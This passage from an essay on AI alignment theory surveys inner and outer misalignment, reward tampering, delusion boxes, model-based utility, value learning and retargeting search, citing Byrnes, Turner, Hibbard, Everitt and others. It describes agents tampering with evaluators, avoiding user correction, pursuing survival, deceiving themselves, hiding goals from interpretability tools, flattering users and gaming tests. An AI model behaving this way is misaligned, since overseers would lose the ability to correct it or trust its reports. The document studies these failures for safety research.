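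Other examples are also hard to classify. In *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment*, an AI that earns rewards for correct answers kidnaps people and forces them to ask it easy questions. This looks like an outer failure because a reward function that penalized kidnapping would have prevented it, but it also looks like an inner one because the reward seems correct for the narrow task of answering questions. Commenters on *A misalignment taxonomy* disagreed about how to classify a bias that gradient descent introduces even though the examples and the reward are good. One called it an outer failure, and another called it inner because it makes the AI depart from its objective. *Outer vs inner misalignment* offers three and a half definitions of the two terms.

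In an older dispute, one researcher argued that bad behaviour after deployment always comes from a faulty training objective or from imperfect optimization. On that view, an agent with a misaligned inner goal is a separate cause of failure only if it exploits flaws in the optimization. The reply was that this counts nearly every failure after deployment as an outer one, although researchers had coined "inner alignment" to name a particular failure of generalization.

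Byrnes's definition at least gives the quiz a consistent answer. Both scenarios are inner failures, because the AI was never rewarded in training for behaviour the programmers didn't want. The quiz's author accepted that this rule is coherent but doubted its usefulness, since most real failures will have mixed causes. For example, if the evaluator wrongly passed three patches in 10,000 and the agent later writes insecure patches every week, it is unclear whether three wrong scores are enough to make this an outer failure.

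A perfect evaluator would remove the difficulty, because training would contain no wrong scores. So the split between outer and inner failures is easier to apply when the evaluator is better than any human. It is also less informative, because every remaining failure is inner, whether the agent values the evaluator's report or has misunderstood what customers need.

The quiz's author preferred to use the two ideas to organize a plan for building aligned AI. Developers would decide what counts as good feedback, build a process that provides it, and look for new situations in which the AI would act badly. They could fix the bad behavior by adding those situations to training or by changing the AI's architecture. This usefully connects each part to something developers can do.

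### A value function that predicts the reward too well

Byrnes concedes that the split handles reward hacking badly. Suppose the value function predicts the reward of every plan perfectly. A plan to hack the reward function and set it to the maximum would get a very high rating, and the agent would carry it out. If the value function rates that plan low, it has mispredicted the reward, which is inner misalignment by definition.

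He proposes to stop using the reward as the standard and instead to call an update to the value function good if it brings the agent's estimates closer to what the designers intend. An update that makes "secretly hack the reward function" look better is then bad, even though it improves the predictions and so counts as progress on inner alignment.

Whether an accurate value function favors tampering depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose honest work earns an average reward of $h$ per step. Tampering takes $T$ steps, during which the evaluator notices and gives −1 each time, and afterwards the agent receives 1 at every step forever. With discount factor $\gamma$, tampering is worth more than honest work when

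$$-\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma^T}{1-\gamma} > \frac{h}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma^T > \frac{1+h}{2}.$$

If $h = 0.9$, the right-hand side is 0.95. An agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ stays honest even if tampering takes only one step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it tampers unless the evaluator can penalize it for at least six steps, and with $\gamma = 0.999$ for at least 52. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, makes the same point without numbers in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022). An evaluator can penalize tampering at first, but an agent that cares enough about later rewards will gain more from controlling the score than it loses from the penalties.

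A more accurate evaluator helps a little. It no longer rejects sound patches, which raises $h$, and it may notice a tampering attempt sooner, which raises $T$. Tampering would gain nothing if honest work always earned the maximum, but some repairs will fail however well the evaluator judges them. Accuracy also doesn't protect the evaluator once the agent controls the computer that runs it. As Turner points out, any scoring procedure has to exist physically, and a capable enough agent can change its output. So the dilemma remains even for an evaluator that never makes a mistake, unless something also keeps the agent away from it.

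The alternative is to accept some inner misalignment. A person who refuses an addictive drug is misaligned with the brain's reward, and is better off for it. One commenter on Byrnes's dilemma concluded that nobody should want "perfect inner alignment", and Byrnes thought the two of them basically agreed.

### Turner's argument that reward shapes the agent

Turner rejects the strategy of writing down what we want as a precise objective, training on it, and getting the AI to care about that objective alone. He thinks finding such an objective and making the AI care about nothing else are both extremely hard, and neither is necessary. His main reason is that a reward changes an agent without having to describe what the agent should want. He compares reward to a chisel, which doesn't need to look like the statue it carves.

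The simplest rule for training a policy directly shows what he means. After an attempt $\tau$, which includes any reasoning the agent wrote down, the weights change by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau).$$

The reward $r$ is a single number that scales the change. The rest of the formula gives the direction that would make that attempt more likely. Suppose two agents submit the same patch and earn the same reward, but one reasoned about how to close the hole and the other about how to satisfy the scanner. Training then reinforces different reasoning in each.

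An inaccurate reward can therefore sometimes be better than an accurate one. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. Lifted paws are not the trainer's goal, but rewarding them leads the dog towards standing. This example conflicts with Byrnes's expectation that replacing an accurate reward with an inaccurate one only makes things worse. Turner seems right that there are exceptions, at least early in training, but a trainer who never stopped rewarding lifted paws would probably get a dog that only lifts its paws.

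Turner also appeals to how people come to have values. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't trying to trigger his brain's reward circuitry. People who do pursue that reward directly can fare badly. A 1986 medical report described a woman with an electrode in her brain for chronic pain, who found that the current also gave her erotic pleasure. She began spending whole days stimulating herself, neglected her family and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. Turner concludes that human values have only arisen through what the usual terms call inner alignment failures. He counts this as about one bit of evidence, which would move even odds to two to one against the outer and inner approach.

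An agent can also have more than one goal. If it cares about both protecting people and making paperclips, it may choose plans that do both. Turner admits that this works only if the agent cares about people strongly enough. It might decide to get rid of a weak value, as a person might go to therapy to overcome a fear of spiders.

One of his examples shows that accurate scores can do damage. Developers train an AI that already cares about people, and they search for situations in which it would leave the laboratory without permission. They find one in which it wrongly believes that someone outside is dying and that asking first would take too long. It leaves, and they penalize it. An evaluator that knew all the facts would probably give the same penalty, because nobody was dying and the AI broke a rule. Training on that penalty would still make the AI less willing to help someone in danger.

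Turner also thinks scores matter most in the early and middle stages of training. A very capable agent could secretly set its own learning rate to zero if it didn't want to change, or choose its own rewards if it did. If Turner is right, a superhuman evaluator would be most useful while the agent is still weak enough for people to judge much of its work themselves.

Some of Turner's opponents defend weaker versions of the split. Paul Christiano told him that the reward only has to track what people want closely enough that the agent can't predict where the two differ in the situations it can reach. Hubinger offered a definition in which the reward only has to describe the desired goal, such as collecting gold coins, and the agent has to end up with that goal. Turner objected much less to this, since a reward that can be fooled would then be acceptable as long as training produced an agent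 that wanted coins. Hubinger has also said that the biggest mistake in the original terms was to presume that the right way to build an aligned model is to find an aligned objective and then a model that optimizes for it.

A reader of Turner's essay accepted that rewards only shape an agent, but thought this made alignment harder because it gives developers even less control over the result. Turner doesn't expect anyone to have a precise theory of how training shapes goals by the time it is needed. Byrnes is also fairly pessimistic about finding a reward function and training environment that reliably produce an AI with a chosen goal. He notes that many adults care for their children but many do not, so the human case gives no strong reason to expect success.

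Turner's argument also applies less directly to Byrnes's agent than to a policy that training shapes directly. A policy network never has to represent the reward, whereas training keeps pushing a value function to predict it. In situations that training covers, the value function will tend to agree with the reward, an agreement Turner thinks unnecessary, and to value the evaluator's report wherever that is the better predictor of reward.

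### Language models that learn different things from similar feedback

Turner ("TurnTrout") also worked on the experiment in which training on perfectly labelled answers made a model game tests more often. He called the result a win for his view, because the training answers were honest while the reasoning behind them often wasn't. One commenter replied that researchers had worried about policies getting high reward for the wrong reasons long before Turner's essays. Another said the experiment supports the claim that training on a line of reasoning makes that reasoning more common, but not that training reinforces whatever computation produced an answer. The weights might instead change in some easier way that yields the same words.

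Azarbal and colleagues found that the training increased gaming in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often gamed tests to begin with. In every model, though, it left more gaming than ordinary training on the same honest answers did. A commenter suggested training on the answers without the reasoning, which would test Turner's explanation more directly. Azarbal has also described reversing the method, so that a model writes answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and developers then reinforce those answers under a more tolerant prompt.

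In 2025, two groups introduced a related method called inoculation prompting, in which developers change the training prompts to explicitly justify the unwanted behaviour. The model then associates the behaviour with those prompts and is less likely to show it without them. Earlier studies had found that training a model on something narrow, such as insecure code, could make it misbehave in many unrelated ways. Anthropic tested inoculation prompting in its 2025 research on reward hacking in production training, and reported that presenting reward hacking as acceptable removed this wider misbehaviour, even though the model still learned to hack.

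This is good evidence for Towards_Keeperhood's framing of the question. The scoring was equally flawed with and without the changed prompt, and the model exploited it both times, yet it generalized differently. But the method probably relies on what a language model has already learned from human text about permission and cheating. Byrnes's agent starts from random weights and would have to learn these distinctions first.

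A model can also learn something better than its feedback. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and called the result weak-to-strong generalization. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the strong models corrected some of the weaker models' errors without seeing the true answers. They did better still if they had first trained on related material without labels, which fits the idea that a model corrects errors when it already has a clear concept of what the labels are about. Exact agreement with the evaluator would have been worse here, because the strong models would have copied every mistake. They did copy some errors, probably the systematic ones, such as a habit of rewarding flattery.

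### Training with a description of the evaluator

Harris and colleagues designed their own method for systematic errors of this kind. During training, each prompt includes a label that describes the evaluator's faults. At deployment, the label describes a better evaluator than any the model trained with. If the model has learned how its behaviour should depend on the label, it may behave as the better evaluator would want, without anyone having to build that evaluator.

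The researchers first tried this on political bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote responses to political prompts from four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate them. They trained one version with the correct viewpoint label on each prompt, another with randomly shuffled labels, and a baseline with no labels. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each model helped opposite sides equally well on 1,350 new pairs of prompts. For this test, the labelled model received the label "UNBIASED", which had not appeared in its training.

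| Model | Even-handed | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 49.8% | 0.038 |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4% | 0.035 |
| Correct labels | 64.8% | 0.005 |
| Before any of this training | 82.0% | 0.087 |

The correct labels helped, but the original model was more even-handed than any of the trained ones. The biased data lowered the baseline's score by about 32 percentage points, and the labels recovered 15 of them. Harris and colleagues answer that the original model was never trained on the biased data, so it isn't evidence of whether a model can recover from such data. That is fair, but a developer who had the choice would get a better result on this measure by skipping the training. The judge is also from the same model family as the model that wrote the training responses, so Harris and colleagues treat the gains only as an indication.

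Their other experiment used reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct, and half of the answers were wrong. The reward depended on a suggestibility level $s$, which varied from 0.5 to 1.5:

| | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| User is right | the larger of 1 and $s$ | 0 |
| User is wrong | $s$ | 1 |

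When $s$ is above 1, agreeing with a wrong answer earns more reward than correcting it. Since $s$ averages 1, a model that isn't shown $s$ earns the same average reward whether it always agrees or is always accurate. The rewards alone therefore don't favor honesty over flattery. A model given $s$ in a label can earn more than with either strategy by correcting users when $s$ is below 1 and agreeing when it is above 1. Harris and colleagues then tested the model with the label set to zero, a level of strictness that never occurred in training.

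Over nine runs, the model with correct labels wrongly agreed with the user at an average rate of 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for the baseline and 47.6% with shuffled labels. Its accuracy averaged 73.8%, compared with 51.5% for the baseline and 48.4% with shuffled labels. But its results varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed, with a standard deviation of 15.8 percentage points for wrong agreement and 19.3 for accuracy. In six runs the model learned to follow the label closely, and in the other three it stayed about as sycophantic as the original model, which had an accuracy of 52.6%. The averages therefore don't describe a typical run well.

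The method's success in six runs is striking because the rewards were the same for all three versions. But the labelled model had already earned more for honesty than for flattery at the stricter levels it met in training, so it only had to extend a pattern. Extending it to plans that no human can judge would be a much bigger step. A model might also use the label only as a clue to which real evaluator it faces, and disregard a description of one that doesn't exist. Harris and colleagues think this is unlikely to defeat the method entirely, but they are unsure. They also argue that describing how one gives feedback is easier than giving feedback that reflects exactly what one wants. That seems right for known faults such as suggestibility, but developers can't describe a fault they haven't noticed.

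### Where the 2025 exchange ended

The exchange took place under Byrnes's *steve2152's Shortform* (2019), a page of short notes that he still adds to. Towards_Keeperhood began it with the worry that solving both problems might not be enough. The part of the agent that produces plans might come to contain a smarter optimizer with its own goals, which could propose plans that serve those goals but look excellent to a well-aligned value function. Byrnes thought this unlikely, because programmers would design the world model to search for good models of the world rather than for arbitrary programs that might include whole agents. He worried more that an agent would plan something terrible with all its parts working as designed. Towards_Keeperhood conceded that the original objection had not been concrete enough.

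They still disagreed about terminology. Towards_Keeperhood complained that the outer and inner framing makes it sound as if the agent only has to internalize the reward, and Byrnes took this as support for the term "goal misgeneralization". Towards_Keeperhood later suggested "reward specification" for the outer problem and thought the inner problem probably shouldn't have a name at all, comparing it to having a word for landing a person on the moon except for the part where the rocket might fly in the wrong direction. Towards_Keeperhood also expected sufficiently smart agents to reflect on their goals and form something like a utility function. Byrnes avoids that term because nothing in the agent's code corresponds to it.

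Byrnes and Towards_Keeperhood ended up disagreeing about little of substance. Both accept that an agent can earn rewards for the wrong behaviour, or for the right behaviour with the wrong motives, and that it helps to tell these apart. Both think a value function can fit all its rewards and still be badly wrong about a new plan. Neither expects to solve alignment by solving the outer and inner problems separately. Byrnes would rather look for methods that help with both, such as tools for reading what an agent is thinking. Towards_Keeperhood concluded that they probably agreed "basically everywhere".

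## The view that the goal should be defined on the agent's world model

If rewards can't determine which goal an agent learns, designers could instead write a utility function that scores states of the world as the agent's world model represents them. The planner would then choose plans by that score. Researchers have worked on versions of this idea since at least 2007, mostly to stop agents from tampering with their rewards. Towards_Keeperhood contrasted it with Byrnes's approach.

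### Predicted rewards and predicted states

Both kinds of agent use a world model to predict where a plan $\pi$ leads. A reward maximizer picks the plan with the highest expected sum of future rewards. The alternative picks the plan with the highest expected utility:

$$\pi_{\text{reward}} = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t \,\Big|\, \pi\Big], \qquad \pi_{\text{utility}} = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t u(z_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big].$$

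Here $r_t$ is the reward signal that will arrive at time $t$, $z_t$ is the world model's predicted state at that time, and $u$ is a fixed function. The reward is an event in the world, and a plan can alter the machine that produces it. The planner computes the utility now, from the prediction, so the utility is not an event in the predicted future.

Suppose the maintenance agent finds a security hole that an honest repair would close with probability 0.7. Altering the evaluator's report always produces the verdict "secure" but leaves the hole open. Let $u$ be 1 if the service is secure and 0 otherwise.

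| Plan | Expected reward | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Honest repair | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Alter the report | 1 | 0 |

Both agents make the same predictions, including that the altered report would bring a reward of 1, but the utility maximizer gives that reward no weight.

The two agents differ in more than notation, because the reward maximizer plans with its function as it will be later rather than as it is now. Programmers could write a reward function that computes $u$ from the agent's internal state, and the two agents would then get the same numbers. But the reward maximizer would still compare futures by what that program will return in them, including futures in which the agent has rewritten the program.

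In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes an agent that already has part of this design. Its desires are defined on its world model, but a separate learning rule keeps editing them to match the reward. A fixed utility function removes this editing. Inner alignment in Byrnes's sense then no longer applies, because there is no reward for the learned values to match.

### The delusion box

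The standard test case for these designs is a thought experiment from 2011. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau gave an agent a "delusion box", a device that runs a program written by the agent and can change the agent's observations before they reach it. They modelled the agent on AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable explanation of its observations.

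Suppose the agent's reward is part of its observation and lies between 0 and 1. It earns an average of $\bar r$ without the box, and it believes with probability $P$ that the box exists. If it programs the box to show a reward of 1, it expects at least $P$. If it doesn't, it expects at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which generously assumes perfect rewards in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box no later than when

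$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that honestly earns 0.5 switches by the time $P$ passes 0.67, and one that honestly earns 0.875 switches by the time $P$ passes 0.89. Only an agent that already earns the maximum has nothing to gain by switching. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent can explore until it is as sure of the box as it needs to be.

Pursuing a goal instead of a reward doesn't help if the agent judges success by what it observes. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent gets its utility once, when its observations meet the goal, and the utility halves with each step of delay. If reaching the goal without the box takes ten steps and the box can display the signs of success in three, the agent uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or less than 1%. An agent that wants to predict its observations also uses the box, to make them predictable. Of Ring and Orseau's four agents, only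 the one that wants to learn about its environment doesn't use the box constantly, because the box would hide what it wants to learn.

An agent that feeds itself false rewards may still be harmful. Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can read and rewrite the agent's code. They argue that in such environments, an optimal reward maximizer with a delusion box behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because only losing its code could interrupt its perfect rewards. They showed this for a simple case in which the environment could replace the agent's code only with a trivial program, and described most of their results as arguments rather than proofs.

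### Utility computed from a learned model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, started from the fact that people can avoid this trap. When his dogs were out of sight, he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared about their happiness rather than what he could see. A film changes his observations, but he knows it is make-believe, so it doesn't change his model of the real world.

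His agent computes utility in two steps. It first looks for the program $q$ that best explains its history $h$ of actions and observations, with a preference for short programs. It then averages the utility over the internal states that the program might have gone through:

$$q = \arg\max_{q'} P(h \mid q')\, 2^{-|q'|}, \qquad u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z).$$

Here $|q'|$ is the length of the program $q'$ in bits, and $z$ is a possible history of the program's internal states. If the maintenance agent's model gives a probability of 0.8 that the service is secure, the utility is 0.8, whatever the scanner reports.

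In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent can observe a switch that is randomly set to on or off every four steps. The agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly guesses the switch's next position. It can predict three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.875$. If it leaves the delusion box on, it can't see the switch and averages 0.5. An agent scored instead on whether its guess matches its observation could program the box to display whatever it had guessed.

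| Utility depends on | Box off | Box always on |
|---|---|---|
| The observation | 0.875 | 1 |
| The switch, as the model represents it | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The agent can learn that the switch and the observation are different things. If it turns the box on for a step or two and then off, the old observation usually comes back, so something outside the agent must have stored it. After a training period, the agent adopts its permanent utility function. The description of the switch in that function has to match a variable in the learned model.

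The agent has no incentive to tamper because it needs accurate observations to do well. This reason applies only if the world stays partly unpredictable. Hibbard notes that, with this kind of utility function, an agent that has an accurate model of a deterministic world has no reason to keep observing it. The agent would also gain nothing from the box. Hibbard also acknowledges that he gave two examples, not a proof for a broad class of agents.

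An agent considering whether to rewrite its utility function so that every state scores 1 would judge that plan with its current function. The rewritten agent would have no reason to guess well, so its future would score about 0.5 under the current function instead of 0.875. Hibbard proved that an agent will not make such a change if it discounts the future at a constant rate, changes itself only for a strict improvement, and runs a program that the environment can neither read nor write. Ring and Orseau had dropped that last condition to make their agents more realistic. The result also applies to an agent with a bad utility function, which would see no benefit in having it repaired.

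### Scoring imagined futures with the present reward function

Designers can get much of the same protection without giving up reward functions. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a proposal that Jürgen Schmidhuber made in 2007. At time $k$, the agent imagines future states $S_t$ and scores them with the reward function it has at time $k$. If $\Theta_t$ stands for the settings of the reward function at time $t$, the change is from

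$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\text{to}\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

Their example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function starts out wrong and rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the settings itself by stepping on certain squares. Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, and each object counts as +1 or −1:

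| Reward function | Diamond only | Rocks only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: rocks +1, diamonds −1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Corrected: rocks −1, diamonds +1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Tampered: both +1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A standard agent can choose the row as well as the column, so it sets both values to +1 and collects all three objects for a score of 3. An agent that scores futures with its current function stays in the top row, because tampering would lead it to collect all three objects, which scores only 1 in that row.

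Whether the agent avoids the user depends on whether it plans for its own future changes of mind. If it does, it predicts that meeting the user would lead it to bring the diamond, which its present function scores at −1, so it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. Alternatively, the agent can choose each action as if its present function would also govern all its later actions. It then expects no loss from being corrected, so it doesn't avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

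Both versions remove the incentive to tamper, but only the version that ignores future changes leaves people free to fix a mistake. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. When nobody has managed to specify the goal correctly, being able to change it seems more important. Although an agent that ignores future changes doesn't resist correction, it has no reason to seek it.

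These results rest on assumptions that could fail in practice. The reward function has to be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The function also has to score the state of the world and not its own settings. For the agent that plans around future changes, the settings must contain no information about how the world works, or the agent might alter them to learn from the user's reaction.

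### When designers are unsure of the goal

A fixed utility function requires designers to know what to write. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed giving the agent a set of possible utility functions and a rule for updating their probabilities. The agent then picks the action

$$\arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h),$$

so it judges each possible history $h$ by the utility functions that would be probable if that history came about. The history here includes everything the agent has done and observed.

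*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates Dewey's rule with a drone that must deliver a sandwich to a customer who is either at home or at work. Suppose the two are equally likely, a correct delivery is worth 1, and finding out where the customer is subtracts 0.1. Guessing is worth 0.5. Under Dewey's rule, finding out is worth 0.9, because the drone will have the right utility function when it delivers. If the drone instead judged every future by its present even mixture of the two utility functions, each destination would always be worth 0.5, and finding out would lower that to 0.4. Scoring futures with the present utility function prevents tampering, but it can also remove the motive to learn what people want.

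Judging actions by future utility functions can be dangerous because it can reward an agent for manipulating those functions. Suppose a customer is equally likely to be at home or at work, home deliveries always succeed, and deliveries to work succeed half the time. A drone that learns the customer's true location expects a utility of $(1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75$, ignoring the utility it loses by asking. If it can pressure the customer into saying "home", and its rule takes every such statement at face value, it expects 1. To prevent this, the rule has to give no weight to statements that the drone caused.

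Everitt and colleagues examine two ways to build such a rule. In direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. The agent can't change that fact, so feedback is useful to it only as information. But the designers have to specify how feedback, including feedback the agent has tampered with, relates to what the user wants, and the agent never observes the intended reward function. If the designers get this relationship wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. It might also interrogate the user by force, since that would provide information too.

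The other way is for the agent to predict what its reward function would have become if it had followed some harmless fixed policy, and then pursue that reward. In the grid, the policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have switched the reward to diamonds, so it collects diamonds. This avoids specifying how feedback relates to intentions, but the agent must predict how people would have behaved in a situation that never happened. It may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in that situation.

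### An agent that corrupts its own beliefs

An agent that scores with its present reward function can still give that function false inputs. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving. Hibbard's approach deals with this by scoring the agent's beliefs instead of its sensor readings. The car's model includes the car's own actions, so it predicts that exploiting the bug will leave the car where it is. Hibbard stressed that an agent whose utility took no account of its actions could not recognize that some of them would blind it.

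But the agent could then raise its score by changing its own beliefs. Suppose the maintenance agent considers deleting the bug report along with its own memory of the hole. If it applies $u$ to the state it now predicts, in which the hole is still open, the plan scores 0. If it applies $u$ to the belief it will have later, that the service is secure, the plan scores 1. An honest repair scores 0.7, so the second method makes self-deception the best plan. The protection therefore requires the planner to use its present world model as well as its present utility function.

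Defining the goal on the agent's world model is difficult because the agent also has to keep learning. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a model represents 90% confidence in one state as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A function that reads the first number would then reward the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. An agent that anticipates this might resist improvements to its world model. As with changes to the reward function, an agent designed to ignore changes to its world model when it plans has no incentive to interfere with them, provided the model is private and the reward function is fixed.

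Under those conditions, Everitt and colleagues conclude that rewards based on beliefs solve the problem of false inputs, but only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly and the agent's observations can reveal whether it has done the task. They place this under outer alignment in the 2019 sense, and they leave open how to specify a good reward function.

### Retargeting a search

The early proposals assume that designers build the goal in from the start. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, suggested changing the goal after training. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he argues that with good enough tools for reading a network's internals, developers could skip more complicated schemes and "just retarget the search". They would find the part of the network that searches for plans, find the internal concept that represents what they want, and make that concept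 the target of the search.

This approach assumes that the network contains a search process that works for any target. A network that can perform $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans, so much of its ability may lie in its habits for generating plans, and those habits may suit only the old goal. A strong chess program combines search with learned estimates of who is winning. If programmers retargeted it to keep as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but the estimates and the tables of solved endgames would be of little use. The approach also needs nearly complete interpretability tools. A developer who has found only half of the search process can't retarget it, whereas an AI critic in a debate could use partial tools to point to one suspicious part of its opponent's network. A deceptive agent might also hide its real goal from the tools.

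Assuming an explicit search is more reasonable for Byrnes's agent, because programmers write its planner. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal developed in a training program under Wentworth, makes the same assumption. Its agent is based on EfficientZero, a game-playing system with a learned world model and a search procedure. Developers train the world model only to predict observations. One program then looks in the world model for the human operator and estimates how the operator behaves, and another infers the utility function that behaviour serves. A planner with a hard-coded search maximizes this function, which scores sequences of latent states.

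The inference favors utility functions that are simple and that the operator seems good at maximizing. Let $g(U)$ measure how well the operator does by the function $U$, as the negative logarithm of the probability that a random policy would do at least as well. Let $K(U)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program for $U$. Then

$$P(U) \propto 2^{-K(U)}\, 2^{\,g(U)} .$$

Suppose "the operator wants the service to be secure" takes 20 bits to describe, and one random policy in 1,024 does as well as the operator, so $g$ is 10. The hypothesis then has a weight of $2^{10-20} = 2^{-10}$. Under a rival hypothesis, the operator wanted to type exactly what she typed, including the mistakes. This fits her behavior better, with a $g$ of 30, but takes 50 bits to describe, so its weight is $2^{30-50} = 2^{-20}$, about a thousand times lower. The method therefore doesn't treat her mistakes as part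 of her goal. According to the proposal, weighting simplicity and skill equally is probably not ideal.

It also lists serious problems. The program that looks for agents might pick out a chess program or a thermostat, which has a simpler goal than a person and pursues it more successfully. People may be so far from maximizing any utility function that they would not accept the one inferred for them. And a practical planner can't search every future, so it needs learned shortcuts that predict which plans a full search would favor. Those shortcuts might be wrong in new situations or develop goals of their own. This brings back the inner alignment problem, with the utility function in place of the reward.

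The three people behind the proposal became less confident in it. One first thought inner misalignment was not a core problem for this kind of agent, but later saw it as the proposal's main problem. Another came to doubt that the first general AI would have this architecture, and expected a powerful learned search inside a single trained network. The third still hoped that good versions of the two programs would solve the inner problems, but wanted more experiments to test the definitions.

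Byrnes suggests a more limited intervention, in which developers keep training on reward but edit some of the agent's values by hand. They could find the concept "my reward signal" in the world model and fix its value at neutral, so that the agent never wants reward for its own sake. He thinks learning would sometimes have this effect anyway. Once a child has learned that candy predicts a pleasant reward, the prediction errors stop. If the child later learns about the brain signals involved, no error remains to make those signals attractive. In the same way, a perfect evaluator could protect a good goal that the agent learned early, because no prediction errors would make the evaluator's report attractive.

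Byrnes also likes a design in which learned parts of the agent make several separate assessments of a plan, and a short, readable formula combines them. He thinks brains do something like this. For example, a brain might assess how likely a plan is to lead to a large meal, then count that in the plan's favor when the person is hungry and against it when the person is full. The maintenance agent could similarly assess security, speed and cost, and engineers could change the formula's weights without retraining the agent. The assessments would still be learned, so they could be wrong about unusual plans. Byrnes says he has no specific proposal for choosing or training them.

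### Plans that exploit errors in the utility function

Alex Turner objects to any design in which an agent searches for the plans that get the best evaluation. Suppose designers who want diamonds build an agent that looks for plans that a grading procedure will score highly for diamonds. The agent's goal is then high grades rather than diamonds, and the two differ wherever the grader makes a mistake. Turner thinks this holds even if the grader is as good as a smart person's best guess about how many diamonds a plan would produce.

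A planner with a fixed utility function $u$ is a clear example of such an agent, since $u$ is the grader. If $u$ greatly overrates a few rare plans, a planner that considers enough plans will find one of them and prefer it to every plan that $u$ rates accurately. Preventing the agent from tampering with $u$ doesn't help, because the agent never changes $u$. As with an imperfect evaluator, more search makes the errors matter more, but here the planner searches internally, so the developers may see nothing unusual until it acts.

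Errors in the world model create a similar risk, because the planner will favor plans whose results the model overestimates. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard granted that his approach needs an accurate model, but pointed out that an agent with an inaccurate one will fail in simpler ways first. For example, a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die drying their hair. This is a fair answer for ordinary mistakes, which cause trouble for any agent, but a weaker one for rare mistakes that would do no harm unless a planner's search found them.

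A thoughtful agent might avoid the problem by noticing that the plan with the highest score is probably a mistake. Turner expects capable agents to reason this way and to reject a search over all possible plans. This works for errors in the world model, because a plan that won't make the service secure is a bad plan by the agent's own standard. It doesn't work for errors in $u$, because if $u$ gives its highest score to a state in which attackers have the records, that state is the best one by the agent's standard. The agent would need another source of information about what the designers meant, such as Dewey's distribution over utility functions.

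Turner's preferred alternative is an agent that values diamonds directly and uses those values to decide which plans to think of. It would reject a plan that only fooled it into expecting diamonds. Critics reply that this only moves the difficulty. Training might give the agent slightly different values from the intended ones, and if it compares many plans, it will find those that score too highly under its values. The agent would also decide which plans count as tricks, and a plan that its programmers see as an exploit might look to the agent like a clever idea.

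The critics seem right that any agent that compares enough plans will select for errors in whatever it uses to compare them. Turner's objection is still strongest against a fixed utility function, because an agent that applies it exactly as written will never treat an error in the function as a reason to stop.

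## Whether the goal can be found in a learned world model and stays there

A utility function defined on a world model has to refer to something in that model. If programmers write the model, they know which variable stands for "the service is secure". If the agent learns its model from data, somebody has to find a variable with that meaning, and there may not be one. Even if there is, the agent may discard that variable when it learns a better model.

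### People value things as their own models represent them

Wentworth described this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People mostly value things they infer, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which are latent variables in their own models of the world. They also care about the true values of these variables, not just their own estimates. For example, someone may want a person who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, even though they may never find out.

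A latent variable may have no meaning outside the model that contains it. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. The person wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but there are no ghosts for the AI to make happy. The AI could plan with the person's model, which may predict badly, or with its own, which may not contain the things the person cares about.

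The security engineer thinks in terms of servers, attackers and security holes. The maintenance agent may have learned millions of variables for the contents of memory, the timing of messages and the habits of particular users. A break-in would affect many of these variables, but no single one has to represent it. A pointer is the link from the engineer's concept to whichever of the agent's variables represent it.

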